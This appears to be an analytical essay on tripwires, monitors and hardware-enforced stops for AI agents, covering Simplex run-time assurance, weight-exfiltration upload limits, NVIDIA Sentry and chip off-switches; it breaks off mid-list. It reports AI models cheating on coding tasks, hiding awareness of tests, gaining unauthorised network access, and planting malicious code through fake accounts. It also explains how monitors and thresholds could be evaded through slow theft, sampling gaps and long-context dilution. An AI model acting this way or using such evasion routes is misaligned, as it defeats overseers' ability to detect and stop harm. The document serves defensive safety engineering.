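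The remaining option is to look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of language models trained to do this. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have carried some of the information in the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model had registered that it was in a test but did not mention it. However, the training does not explicitly reward texts for being faithful to the model's computation, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods.

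Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed at a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) takes a similar view of monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

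Finding a problem is easier than ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A short calculation shows when this is true. Let *p* be the probability, before an audit, that a model is dangerously misaligned, and let *d* be the share of such models that the audit catches. If the audit never flags a sound model, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

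*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1% if *d* = 90%, but only to about 7% if *d* = 30%. Researchers can estimate *d* by planting faults in models and auditing them, but the estimate may not apply to a model whose faults are hidden in ways nobody thought to plant. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *d* for the models that matter most, so premise 1 holds for now.

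### What partial understanding is good for

Verification is a demanding standard, and developers may not need to meet it. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep the ball in the lane even though the child can't aim. Similarly, developers who can't be sure of aligning a model at the first attempt might still catch the failure and try again.

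Under the plan, developers train a model and audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If they see a warning sign, such as the model pretending to share their aims, they look for the approximate cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model once the warning signs stop, and they keep monitoring it. For example, Anthropic found partially trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

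Anthropic does not think any one of these methods is robust enough to rely on. It expects about half a dozen together, each built to a high standard, to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems of roughly human ability. To get past them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or its readable internal activity, and tell real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones.

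According to the essay, this approach means largely giving up on highly confident arguments for safety, and every round of catching a fault and retraining favours models that get past the audits, whether or not they are aligned. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent audits might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much damage, but that with two or three audits and bad luck, even a handful of rounds could produce a model that evades them. It expects the approach to work less well once systems reason about AI safety much better than people do.

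The Sonnet 4.5 episode supports the essay's main point, because researchers who understood only a small part of the model repaired a test that had stopped working. This is good evidence that interpretability can be useful before it is complete, but it does not refute premise 1. According to the essay itself, developers won't soon be able to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed, so they need many largely independent defences. A tripwire on network traffic would be a suitable one, since a model that had learned to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning would still have to send its data over the network.

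The warning about retraining also applies to tripwires. If developers retrain an agent each time it copies more than 50 gigabytes an hour, until it stays under that limit, they may get an agent that has stopped copying files it shouldn't, or one that copies them at 49 gigabytes an hour. To keep a tripwire informative, developers would have to investigate each trip without using the trips as a training signal.

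### Three meanings of "no understanding"

People who say that a stop requires no understanding of the system can mean three quite different things.

Saying that a stop does not depend on understanding the system may mean that nothing interprets the system while it is running. Circuit breakers work this way, as do watchdog timers, which reset a computer when its software stops sending a regular signal. As with any technical tripwire, all the thinking happens beforehand, when someone chooses the breaker's rating or the timer's interval.

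They may also mean that the designers don't know how the system works inside. A stop is possible in this case too, provided that the designers know every route by which the system's outputs reach the world. A counter on a computer's only network cable gives the same reading for the same traffic whether a language model, an ordinary program or a person at the keyboard sent it. If the computer also has a wireless card that the designers have forgotten about, the counter still measures the cable traffic accurately but misses anything sent wirelessly.

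No tripwire can be independent of understanding in the strongest sense, which would require its designers to understand nothing about the hazard. Someone has to decide to measure network traffic rather than room temperature, and to set the limit at 50 gigabytes rather than 5 or 500. Each choice depends on assumptions about how the harm would happen.

Restarting a computer often fixes a fault that nobody has identified. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) use this in a design for computers that control physical machinery. They describe restarting as an effective way to recover from unknown faults, with a very predictable outcome. Their design includes a base controller that can keep the machine within safe bounds even if it updates the machine's settings only once after each restart. Engineers don't need to know what went wrong in the software, but they must know a great deal about the machine,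 including how far it can drift between updates.

An AI company could halt all its agents every hour, with no other trigger condition. It would still need some idea of how much damage an agent can do in an hour.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers have long used software they can't fully verify to control machines they understand well. The best-known method is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

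The advanced controller provides the useful features, and may be a neural network or any other program too complex to verify. The baseline controller is simple and performs less well, but it comes with a proof that it keeps the machine, which engineers call the plant, safe if the plant starts in one of a certain set of states, called the recoverable region.

Simplex then works as follows:

1. Before operation, the engineers write down the states that the plant must never enter.
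2. They design the baseline controller and compute its recoverable region, *R*.
3. The plant starts in *R* under the advanced controller.
4. At regular intervals of length *T*, a monitor measures the state *x* and computes Reach(*x*, *T*), the set of all states that the plant could be in by the next check.
5. If Reach(*x*, *T*) lies entirely within *R*, the advanced controller stays in charge. If any part lies outside, the baseline controller takes over.

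The plant can't leave *R* before a takeover, because the monitor switches to the baseline controller whenever the plant might leave *R* during the next interval. After a takeover, the baseline controller's proof applies. The monitor therefore only has to establish that the plant will still be recoverable after a command, without assessing whether the command is good.

A car approaching an obstacle makes a simple example. Suppose the baseline controller does nothing except brake, at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. From speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so a state with *d* metres of clear road is recoverable if

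*B*(*d*, *v*) = *v*²/(2*a*) − *d* ≤ 0.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the braking distance is 40 metres. The monitor has to switch to the baseline controller slightly before that point because the car can speed up between checks. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the car may travel 2.0 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop from its higher speed. The baseline controller therefore takes over when less than about 43.2 metres remain. This distance is the same whether the advanced controller has a software fault, has misread the road or is trying to crash.

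The function *B* is an example of a barrier certificate. While the car brakes, each metre it travels reduces *v*²/(2*a*) and *d* by the same amount, so *B* doesn't change. In a collision, *d* = 0 and *v* > 0, so *B* would be positive. A car that begins braking with *B* at zero or below therefore can't collide. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use such functions to find recoverable regions for more complicated machines, and call finding the region a key step in determining when to switch.

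Aviation adopted the idea because of its certification rules. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides from a programme funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that safety-critical aerospace software needs rigorous certification, and that current verification methods can't achieve the required levels for highly complex autonomous systems. Run-time assurance checks the system's behaviour in flight instead of proving everything beforehand. A team under John Schierman at Barron Associates started from Simplex and added several transition controllers and recovery actions. An aircraft in a steep dive, for instance, might have to level out before a basic controller could hold it steady. The Boeing 777 is an early example of a simpler fallback, with a new and sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

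Simplex does not require engineers to understand the advanced controller's inner workings, but they must know which states are unsafe, how the plant responds to commands, how strong outside disturbances can be and how quickly the monitor can react. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) adds that they must verify both the switching logic and the baseline controller. A later variant replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with more extensive checks during operation.

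All this knowledge can go out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so the original design may no longer work. If the road in the example is wet and the car can brake only half as hard, a takeover at 43 metres leads to a collision at about 49 km/h, even though the monitor and the baseline controller both work as designed. Wang and colleagues extended Simplex with a component that monitors uncertainty about the plant and with controllers that tolerate some physical faults. The extended design covers a wider range of conditions, but that range is still limited.

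A tripwire on an AI agent resembles Simplex, except that it switches the agent off instead of handing control to a baseline controller. This makes it much simpler to build, since nobody has to design and verify a second agent to take over the work. It also means the tripwire protects people only if halting the agent is safe.

The proof does not carry over to AI agents, however. Engineers can compute the recoverable region of a car because a few equations describe how it moves. No equation gives the number of gigabytes that an agent can send out before the harm becomes irreversible, so a designer who sets the limit at 50 is making an informed guess. Simplex supports the claim that a simple device can contain a complex one that nobody understands, but it doesn't show where the boundary should be for an AI agent.

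### The regress argument

Simplex keeps its monitor separate from the advanced controller so that a fault in the controller does not also put the monitor in doubt. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) defends the more radical claim that no system can reliably decide by reasoning that it ought to stop.

Any finite system's processing sometimes fails, so the system needs a monitor that can suspend it. If the monitor has to infer something like "my processing is compromised, so I should halt", it relies on the same capacity it is supposed to check, and a compromised system can't be trusted to draw that conclusion. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the trigger must be a direct interrupt outside the reasoning it stops, such as a watchdog timer or the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove before the person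 has thought about it.

Asking an AI whether its judgement has gone wrong is a poor test, because it would use that same judgement to answer. Self-diagnosis can still work when a fault leaves the diagnosing part intact. For example, many computers use memory that detects and repairs its own flipped bits. But designers who fear that an AI might deceive them can't assume that it would report honestly about itself.

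A trigger can involve inference, provided it is independent of the system it monitors. At every check, a Simplex monitor predicts where the plant could be a moment later, and this works because the monitor runs verified code that the advanced controller can't affect.

Interrupts are also subject to the regress, since a watchdog timer can break, and so can a second watchdog that checks the first. In practice, engineers end the regress by making the last device simple enough to verify and testing it regularly. Reliability is therefore a good argument for a short chain of simple parts and against using one large language model to supervise another, though it doesn't show that such supervision is logically impossible.

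Sarma gives the example of an autopilot in a storm that receives contradictory readings and carries on smoothly, while a human pilot feels alarm and stops trusting it. Real autopilots can detect such contradictions and disconnect. Air France Flight 447's autopilot did so in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed probes and made their readings inconsistent. Detecting the problem required only comparing a few numbers. The automatic stop worked, but the state that followed was not safe. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic.

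Sarma wants something more demanding than a tripwire. The paper mainly argues that norms can't govern language models trained on human feedback, because training reduces all values to a single score, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any limit. A system governed by norms would need the interrupt built in, and would have to respond to any norm violation, even in unforeseen situations. Sarma therefore classes external filters as ways of managing an instrument, and would presumably say the same of a relay that cuts the network.

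Managing the system as an instrument may be enough for safety, and the controls for doing so are far easier to build. The reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove works because nerves can detect heat on the skin, and a watchdog timer works because a missing signal is just as definite. Nobody has shown how a device could detect a norm violation as directly, without interpreting the situation. A technical tripwire can be as fast and independent as a reflex only when its condition is as measurable as heat.

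## Choosing conditions that can be observed without interpretation

Computers already record a lot about the programs they run, including power use, addresses contacted and bytes sent. To build a technical tripwire, a designer has to find a few readings that change when something dangerous happens and stay within known bounds during ordinary work. There are five kinds of usable conditions.

### Five families of trigger condition

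The simplest conditions are limits on what the system consumes, such as computation, time, money or electric power. An operator who expects a task to take two hours might suspend the agent after six. For training large models, the usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism that would use this count to trigger a pause in AI development. According to the paper, regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours.

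Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer counting training operations to testing directly for dangerous abilities, because such tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train an equally capable model, so a fixed ceiling lets through stronger models every year. Regulators would have to lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. Any cap on resources also misses harms that need few of them, such as deleting a company's database, which takes far less computation than summarising it.

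Boundary crossings are attempts to contact a network address, use a credential or open a file outside a permitted set. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run in an outside evaluator's environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the environment had been misconfigured to allow internet access, although the instructions said Claude had none. A month later, Anthropic was still investigating how far the models had realised that the internet was real. A tripwire for boundary crossings would have triggered at the first packet sent to an outside address, regardless of what the models had realised.

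Boundary conditions miss harm done through permitted channels. That same summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes the most serious result. The agent registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides where users connect from. It then offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, and used a second account to make the change look approved. A trigger on bug-fix submissions would also fire on legitimate coding agents, which submit them routinely. A trigger on Tor connections would have fired in this case, but only if someone had thought to forbid Tor beforehand.

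Integrity conditions compare a file with a record of what it should contain. A modern hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The tripwire stores the hash of the approved weights, recomputes it at intervals and fires if the two differ. Reading a terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes, so the check can't be continuous.

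A model that was dangerous when its developers approved it will pass every such check, and so will an agent whose behaviour changes because of notes it has written to itself. Legitimate changes also cause problems. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests regularly shuffling the order of a model's neurons so that weights stolen piece by piece don't fit together. The shuffled model gives the same answers but has a new hash. Someone must then update the stored hash, and anyone who can do that can also approve a bad file.

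Other tripwires fire when an expected signal fails to arrive. The standard device is the watchdog timer, a counter that runs down at a steady rate, for example from 1,000 to zero in one second. The program resets the counter to 1,000 at the end of each pass through its main loop. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero within a second and sends a pulse to the processor's reset line. Engineers often give the timer its own clock so that a failure of the main clock doesn't stop the countdown. Some timers also fire if the signal arrives too early, because a program stuck in a short loop could otherwise keep resetting the counter.

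The signal proves only that the code sending it still runs. An AI whose software is working will keep resetting the timer even while it copies files it shouldn't touch.

With a dead man's switch, the signal comes from a person. A train driver keeps a pedal pressed, and releasing it applies the brakes. For an AI agent, a supervisor might have to renew permission every hour. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists a security control that works the same way. Accounts with privileged access to its cloud systems must log in again hourly, so stolen credentials soon stop working. A dead man's switch fails if the signal continues without the person's attention. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train left the rails on a curve, and seven people died.

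Decoys are resources that no legitimate task uses, such as a false password in a settings file. Any attempt to log in with it is suspicious, so the designer doesn't need to choose a threshold. The trigger should be the login, not access to the file, because backup programs and search tools read every file they find. Anthropic listed such decoys among its security monitoring measures in 2025, and Babcock and colleagues suggested building false escape routes for an AI to find. An old worry is that a clever system will recognise the trap. A decoy also reveals nothing about an intruder who already has a real password.

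### How engineers choose the conditions that stop a reactor

Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. When a reactor trips, rods that absorb neutrons drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. A safety document for the US EPR reactor design, available on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, lists at least 20 conditions that cause a trip. They include high neutron flux, low coolant flow, low pump speed, and high or low pressure. None is a diagnosis such as "failed valve" or "operator error".

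Neutron flux, the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second, rises and falls with the reactor's power. Coolant flow determines how fast heat leaves the fuel. High pressure can burst pipes, and low pressure lets the water boil into steam, which carries heat away poorly. An NRC description of another plant's trip system gives the general principle that engineers monitor variables tied directly to the equipment's mechanical limits and variables that directly affect how well heat leaves the reactor. If they can't measure a limit directly, they calculate it from other readings.

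Reactor fuel overheats only if it produces too much heat or loses too little, so very different faults show up in the same few readings. A short list of conditions can therefore cover accidents that nobody has foreseen.

Engineers derive the number at which each trip occurs, the set point, by working backwards from the damage:

1. They fix a limit that the fuel must not exceed, such as the temperature at which its metal casing fails.
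2. They simulate accidents, for example the loss of a pump, and find how late a trip can come and still keep the fuel within the limit.
3. They move the set point to the safe side of that value, to allow for sensor error, gradual drift and delay.
4. They also set an "allowable value" slightly beyond the set point. If a routine test shows that a channel would trip only past this value, they treat the channel as faulty.

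In an NRC table of set points, a reactor trips when coolant flow in a loop falls to 90% of its design value, with an allowable value of 88.6%. Accident analyses for similar plants have typically assumed a trip at 87%. The gap of three percentage points allows for errors.

Sometimes accounting for the errors requires a separate calculation. Canada's CANDU reactors have detectors throughout the core that measure neutron flux. Blake and Attia describe a program that Ontario's nuclear stations used for more than 20 years to find the set point for these detectors. The program uses the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and examines the spread of results.

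AI developers usually can't follow this procedure because they have neither an agreed limit nor a simulation of the accident. The theft of model weights is a partial exception, since everyone involved knows the file's size.

### A worked example: weights leaving over a network cable

Suppose a model's weights occupy 1 terabyte and the only cable out of the building carries at most 100 megabits per second. A byte is 8 bits, so sending *W* bytes over a link capped at *C* bits per second takes

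*T* = 8*W* / *C*.

Sending the full terabyte would therefore take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A tripwire set at 1 gigabyte of cumulative outbound data would fire after 80 seconds at full speed, when a thousandth of the weights has been sent.

| Cap on the link | All the weights gone | Trip at 1 GB | Trip at 10 GB | Trip at 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
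| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |

The threshold alone determines how much data leaves before the tripwire triggers, while the cap determines how much time people have to react. With a 10-gigabit link and no tripwire, the weights would be gone before most security teams could respond to an alert.

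Ordinary traffic limits how low the threshold can be set. A chatbot answer of 500 words takes about 3 kilobytes, so a machine could send more than 300,000 of them before reaching 1 gigabyte. But about an hour of high-definition video, one large software package or almost any backup would also reach it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that about 20 people working on AI safety send out 5 gigabytes a week through their use of AI models and agents. With a 1-gigabyte threshold, a counter that never reset would suspend that team's work on the second day.

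The counter therefore has to reset, which lets a patient thief take the weights in small amounts. With a daily reset, the team averages 0.7 gigabytes a day and stays under the limit, but if it works only on weekdays, it averages exactly 1 gigabyte per workday and will often trigger the tripwire. A thief who stays just below the limit needs about 1,000 days to take the weights. With an hourly reset, the team would rarely trigger the tripwire, but the thief would need only six weeks.

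A designer can work backwards from the limit to the threshold, as a reactor engineer does. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and a thief needs at least a tenth of them, so the limit is 100 gigabytes. If the stop takes 5 seconds to act, another 0.06 gigabytes leave before it does. The analysis has to cover slow thefts as well as fast ones. A daily threshold of 50 gigabytes would stop a fast theft before the limit and avoid nearly all false alarms, but a thief could take the whole file in 20 days without exceeding it.

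Servers that answer customers are much harder to protect. Rinberg and colleagues put OpenAI's output at roughly 1 terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model. At that rate a gigabyte passes every 86 seconds, so the tripwire would fire all day. One remedy is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Arithmetic coding does this by having a language model predict the text and using few bits for words the model rated likely. With compressors adapted to particular topics, Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size. Weights compress far less than text, so the operator could lower the cap about elevenfold and stretch a theft from one day to about eleven. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly reduced mathematics and coding answers to about 3% of their original size.

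Redwood Research had earlier estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights without physically breaking into the data centre. It estimated about a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

Whether a limit on outgoing data catches a theft depends on the size of what is stolen. Companies often adapt a model with a small add-on file called a LoRA, which Rinberg and colleagues put at 10 to 200 megabytes. Even the largest of these would take only 16 seconds to send over the 100-megabit link and use a fifth of the 1-gigabyte allowance, and a stolen password would be too small to register.

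### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Anthropic has used a version of this method since 2025. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its report of May that year, described the stronger protections it had adopted for models that might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They included "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the computing environments that held model weights, which Anthropic called more experimental than its other new measures. Security systems could block unusual traffic that suggested a theft. Limits tight enough to make an undetected theft very difficult were still a goal, but introducing the first limits had already forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

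In February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable security controls. It said that they made large thefts of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevented such thefts. The August 2026 risk report still included them, according to rud.is, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which. By the end of that month, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

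Anthropic's descriptions give no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for its models. As described, the control blocks suspicious traffic but leaves the rest of the system running, so it is a network restriction rather than a tripwire.

### Design rules for trigger conditions

A tripwire should have few conditions, because each one adds false alarms and people stop believing alarms that are usually wrong. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to fire without cause. Similarly, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer than they should have been.

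The measurement should need little enough computation to cover all activity. Anthropic's monitors for internal use are language models that read what other models write, and reading everything would be expensive. rud.is reports that one category of traffic was sampled at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the chance that a monitor reads at least one of an agent's 100 harmful exchanges is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Long records also make such monitors less effective. In a hard benchmark that Anthropic described in April 2026, one monitor caught 90% of attacks, but only 5% when very long stretches of harmless text came before and after them. Anthropic noted that the test with added text was less like its real set-up. A byte counter avoids both problems because it counts every packet, and counting a packet takes the same work however many came before it.

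Sensors should be independent of the system they measure and of the controls they check. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's outside contractors ran without the filters that block dangerous biology content. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months. A separate device could have raised the alarm when the usual trickle of flags stopped, as a watchdog timer does when its regular signal stops. For upload limits, Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable and sending it to several unrelated monitors.

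A tripwire should latch, meaning that the system stays suspended until someone resets it. Suppose the 1-gigabyte tripwire cuts the 100-megabit link but automatically restores it a minute later and sets the counter back to zero. Each gigabyte then takes 140 seconds instead of 80, so the thief has the whole terabyte after 39 hours instead of 22. Latching limits the loss to the first gigabyte, provided that someone finds out why the system stopped before resetting it.

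Good readings elsewhere should never offset a breach. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, call such rules non-compensatory and propose them for decisions about releasing AI models. Let *xᵢ* be a reading and *Lᵢ* its limit. A tripwire that fires when the average of the ratios *xᵢ*/*Lᵢ* exceeds 1 won't fire when the ratios are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, because their average is 0.83, even though one reading is twice its limit. A tripwire that fires when the largest ratio exceeds 1 would fire. Averaging is especially risky with an AI that can influence the readings, since it could offset a forbidden transfer by using less power. Reactor engineers do combine measurements when the combination is itself the dangerous quantity, as when temperature and pressure together show how close the water is to boiling, but they don't treat a normal flow rate as offsetting a dangerous pressure.

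Detection and action together must take less time than the harm:

*t*(detect) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm).

A search of past records comes too late to stop what it finds. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search that identified models that had already reached the open internet. If the harm takes less than a second, a tripwire can prevent it only if its condition occurs earlier in the sequence of events. In one case rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee's agent started sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. A tripwire on mass deletion would have limited the damage at best, while one on the permission setting would have fired before any jobs were deleted.

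### Harms that leave no distinctive trace

Designers can often list the permitted conditions instead of the dangerous ones, which the case for tripwires assumed they could list in advance. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked its outside evaluators to allow a test environment only one outside connection by default, to the model's own interface. Any other connection could then trigger a stop, even if nobody had anticipated its purpose. This works well for narrow jobs, but for an agent that does research on the web, the list of permitted addresses would have to include much of the internet.

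Some harms also involve only actions that a system is allowed to take. An assistant that talks an official into a disastrous decision sends a message of ordinary length to a person it is allowed to contact. A research agent that reports a subtly wrong result, perhaps that an unsafe model is safe, uses the same computers for the same number of hours as one that reports the truth. If two actions produce identical readings on every sensor, any rule based on those readings must treat them alike, whatever its threshold. A tripwire that stops the bad advice would therefore also stop good advice that produces the same readings.

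Many of the harms AI companies worry about can't be observed without interpretation. Anthropic's February 2026 report examined eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. Two of them should leave physical traces. A model that copies itself out of the company has to move its weights, and one that keeps an unauthorised copy running inside has to use chips that somebody can count. Secret flaws in code and poisoned training data change files, but so does every legitimate contribution, and comparing hashes can't distinguish the two. The other four have no obvious signature. They are sabotage of particular safety projects, deliberately weak work on safety research in general, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions inside governments.

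Monitors that read content do better, though not on everything. In April 2026, Anthropic expected its monitoring to produce evidence of most of the egregious activity by its models. That expectation did not cover models deliberately doing weak work or threats that require no malicious code.

Scale can make some of these harms visible. A single manipulative message looks like an ordinary one, but an agent that writes to 100,000 strangers in a day exceeds any sensible limit on outgoing messages. A tripwire on volume would keep a mass persuasion campaign small, but it would not protect the official with a single trusted adviser. In that case, developers depend on guardrails, on semantic tripwires despite their problems of interpretation, and on people who check the advice before they act on it.

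## Enforcing the stop in hardware

Even a good trigger condition is useless if the agent can edit the counter it relies on or delete the halt command. Hardware enforcement is meant to prevent this. A stop is hardware-enforced if physical components carry it out and software on the monitored machine can't change or bypass them.

Almost every design for enforcing a stop in hardware still relies on some software, perhaps in a second processor or in the office that signs a permission. The designs differ mainly in how much of that software has to work as intended and how easily an agent could reach it.

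### From a separate process to a cut cable

The least protected stop is a monitoring program that runs as a separate process on the same computer as the agent. The operating system keeps the two apart, but an agent that gains administrator rights can end the monitor like any other program.

A hypervisor can enforce the stop one layer lower. This program divides a physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. An agent with administrator rights in one virtual machine controls only that machine, and the hypervisor can freeze the machine with its memory intact. But hypervisors are large programs, and flaws in them sometimes let code break out of a virtual machine.

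The stop can also run on a separate processor, with its own memory and operating system, between the host and the network. To evade the stop, the agent then has to find a route around this processor or break into it through the traffic it sends.

Circuits on the accelerator chip don't need an operating system. Manufacturing fixes their function, so no program can change it, but engineers also can't repair a design mistake after the chip is sold.

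Finally, a relay can disconnect the power or the network. Disconnecting the network preserves everything in memory but lets the agent keep running on the machine. Cutting the power ends all activity but erases whatever was only in memory and may leave files half-written. An operator could disconnect the network at once and cut the power a few minutes later, after the machine has saved its state, though an agent could spend those minutes deleting files.

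| Where the stop sits | Software that must still work as intended | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The host's operating system and every program with administrator rights | The agent gains those rights and ends the process |
| Hypervisor | The hypervisor and the tools that manage it | A flaw lets code out of the virtual machine |
| Separate processor on the network path | That processor's own system, its rules and its update channel | Traffic takes another route |
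| Circuits on the chip | Whatever decides when to send a signal or a permission | Someone steals the signing key |
| Relay on the power or network line | None for the cut itself, only whatever triggers it | The machine has a second cable |

Designs lower in the table rely on less software but can make fewer distinctions. A process on the host can record which file the agent opened. A device on the cable can count bytes, but it can't read encrypted traffic unless it holds the keys, and a relay can only be open or closed.

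### NVIDIA Sentry

NVIDIA sells a stop that runs on a separate processor. In September 2026 it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, partly in response to reports of agents escaping test environments, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). The platform includes OpenShell, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, and Sentry, which monitors agents from a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles a server's network traffic and security tasks.

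In the layout NVIDIA (2026) describes, the agent's harness runs on conventional processors, and the BlueField-4 DPU sits on the only path from there to the model. This is a good place for a stop because the harness needs a new output from the model for every step. If the DPU cuts the path, the agent can't decide on another action, even if it has taken over the host's operating system. But a script it had already started could keep running unless the quarantine also stops the host's other activity.

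Several of Sentry's checks are fixed rules. A component called DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against rules the operator has written for Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates access policies. Sentry can also check the hash of the agent's container (its program packaged with the files it needs) against an approved value, and the software in the container against an approved inventory. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so Sentry does not have to rely on the agent's reports.

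Other checks use AI models to classify the agent's communications and detect drift from its intended behaviour. The models can classify traffic before it is let through or in parallel as it passes. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") describes these models as a supplement to the operator's rules. The article leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour.

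Whether Sentry acts as a tripwire depends on how the operator configures it. If it blocks a forbidden request and leaves the agent running, it is an ordinary restriction. If it stops the agent because a hash has changed, it is a technical tripwire. If it stops the agent because a classifier flags the agent's plans, it is a semantic tripwire. In that case, the separate processor protects the classifier from tampering but does not make it more accurate.

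An experiment on OpenShell shows why it is useful to have a fixed check behind an AI model. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA had agents spend a total of nine hours trying to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one that contained write access, but OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. One error is too few to estimate a rate, and the experiment did not test Sentry.

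Sentry's own software is another possible weakness. NVIDIA claims that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the policies that BlueField enforces, even on a compromised host. This isolation protects the DPU from the host's operating system, but the DPU must still process traffic that the agent wrote. DOCA Tower does this with Envoy, a widely used open-source program for relaying network traffic, and a flaw in how Envoy handles unusual input could let the agent break into the DPU.

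Much of the platform is already available. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that BlueField-4 was in full production, and anyone can download OpenShell. Sentry is an optional layer that needs supported hardware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. In October, NVIDIA declared the full reference architecture, including Sentry, "now available". It cautioned in the same press release that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages", so a buyer would have to ask which of Sentry's checks are ready for use.

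### Embedded off-switches

A stop on the network path doesn't help if somebody takes the chip elsewhere. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator chip. Every block controls a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right inside the chip, and performs it only while it has permission. The permission works as follows:

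1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed nonce is the licence.
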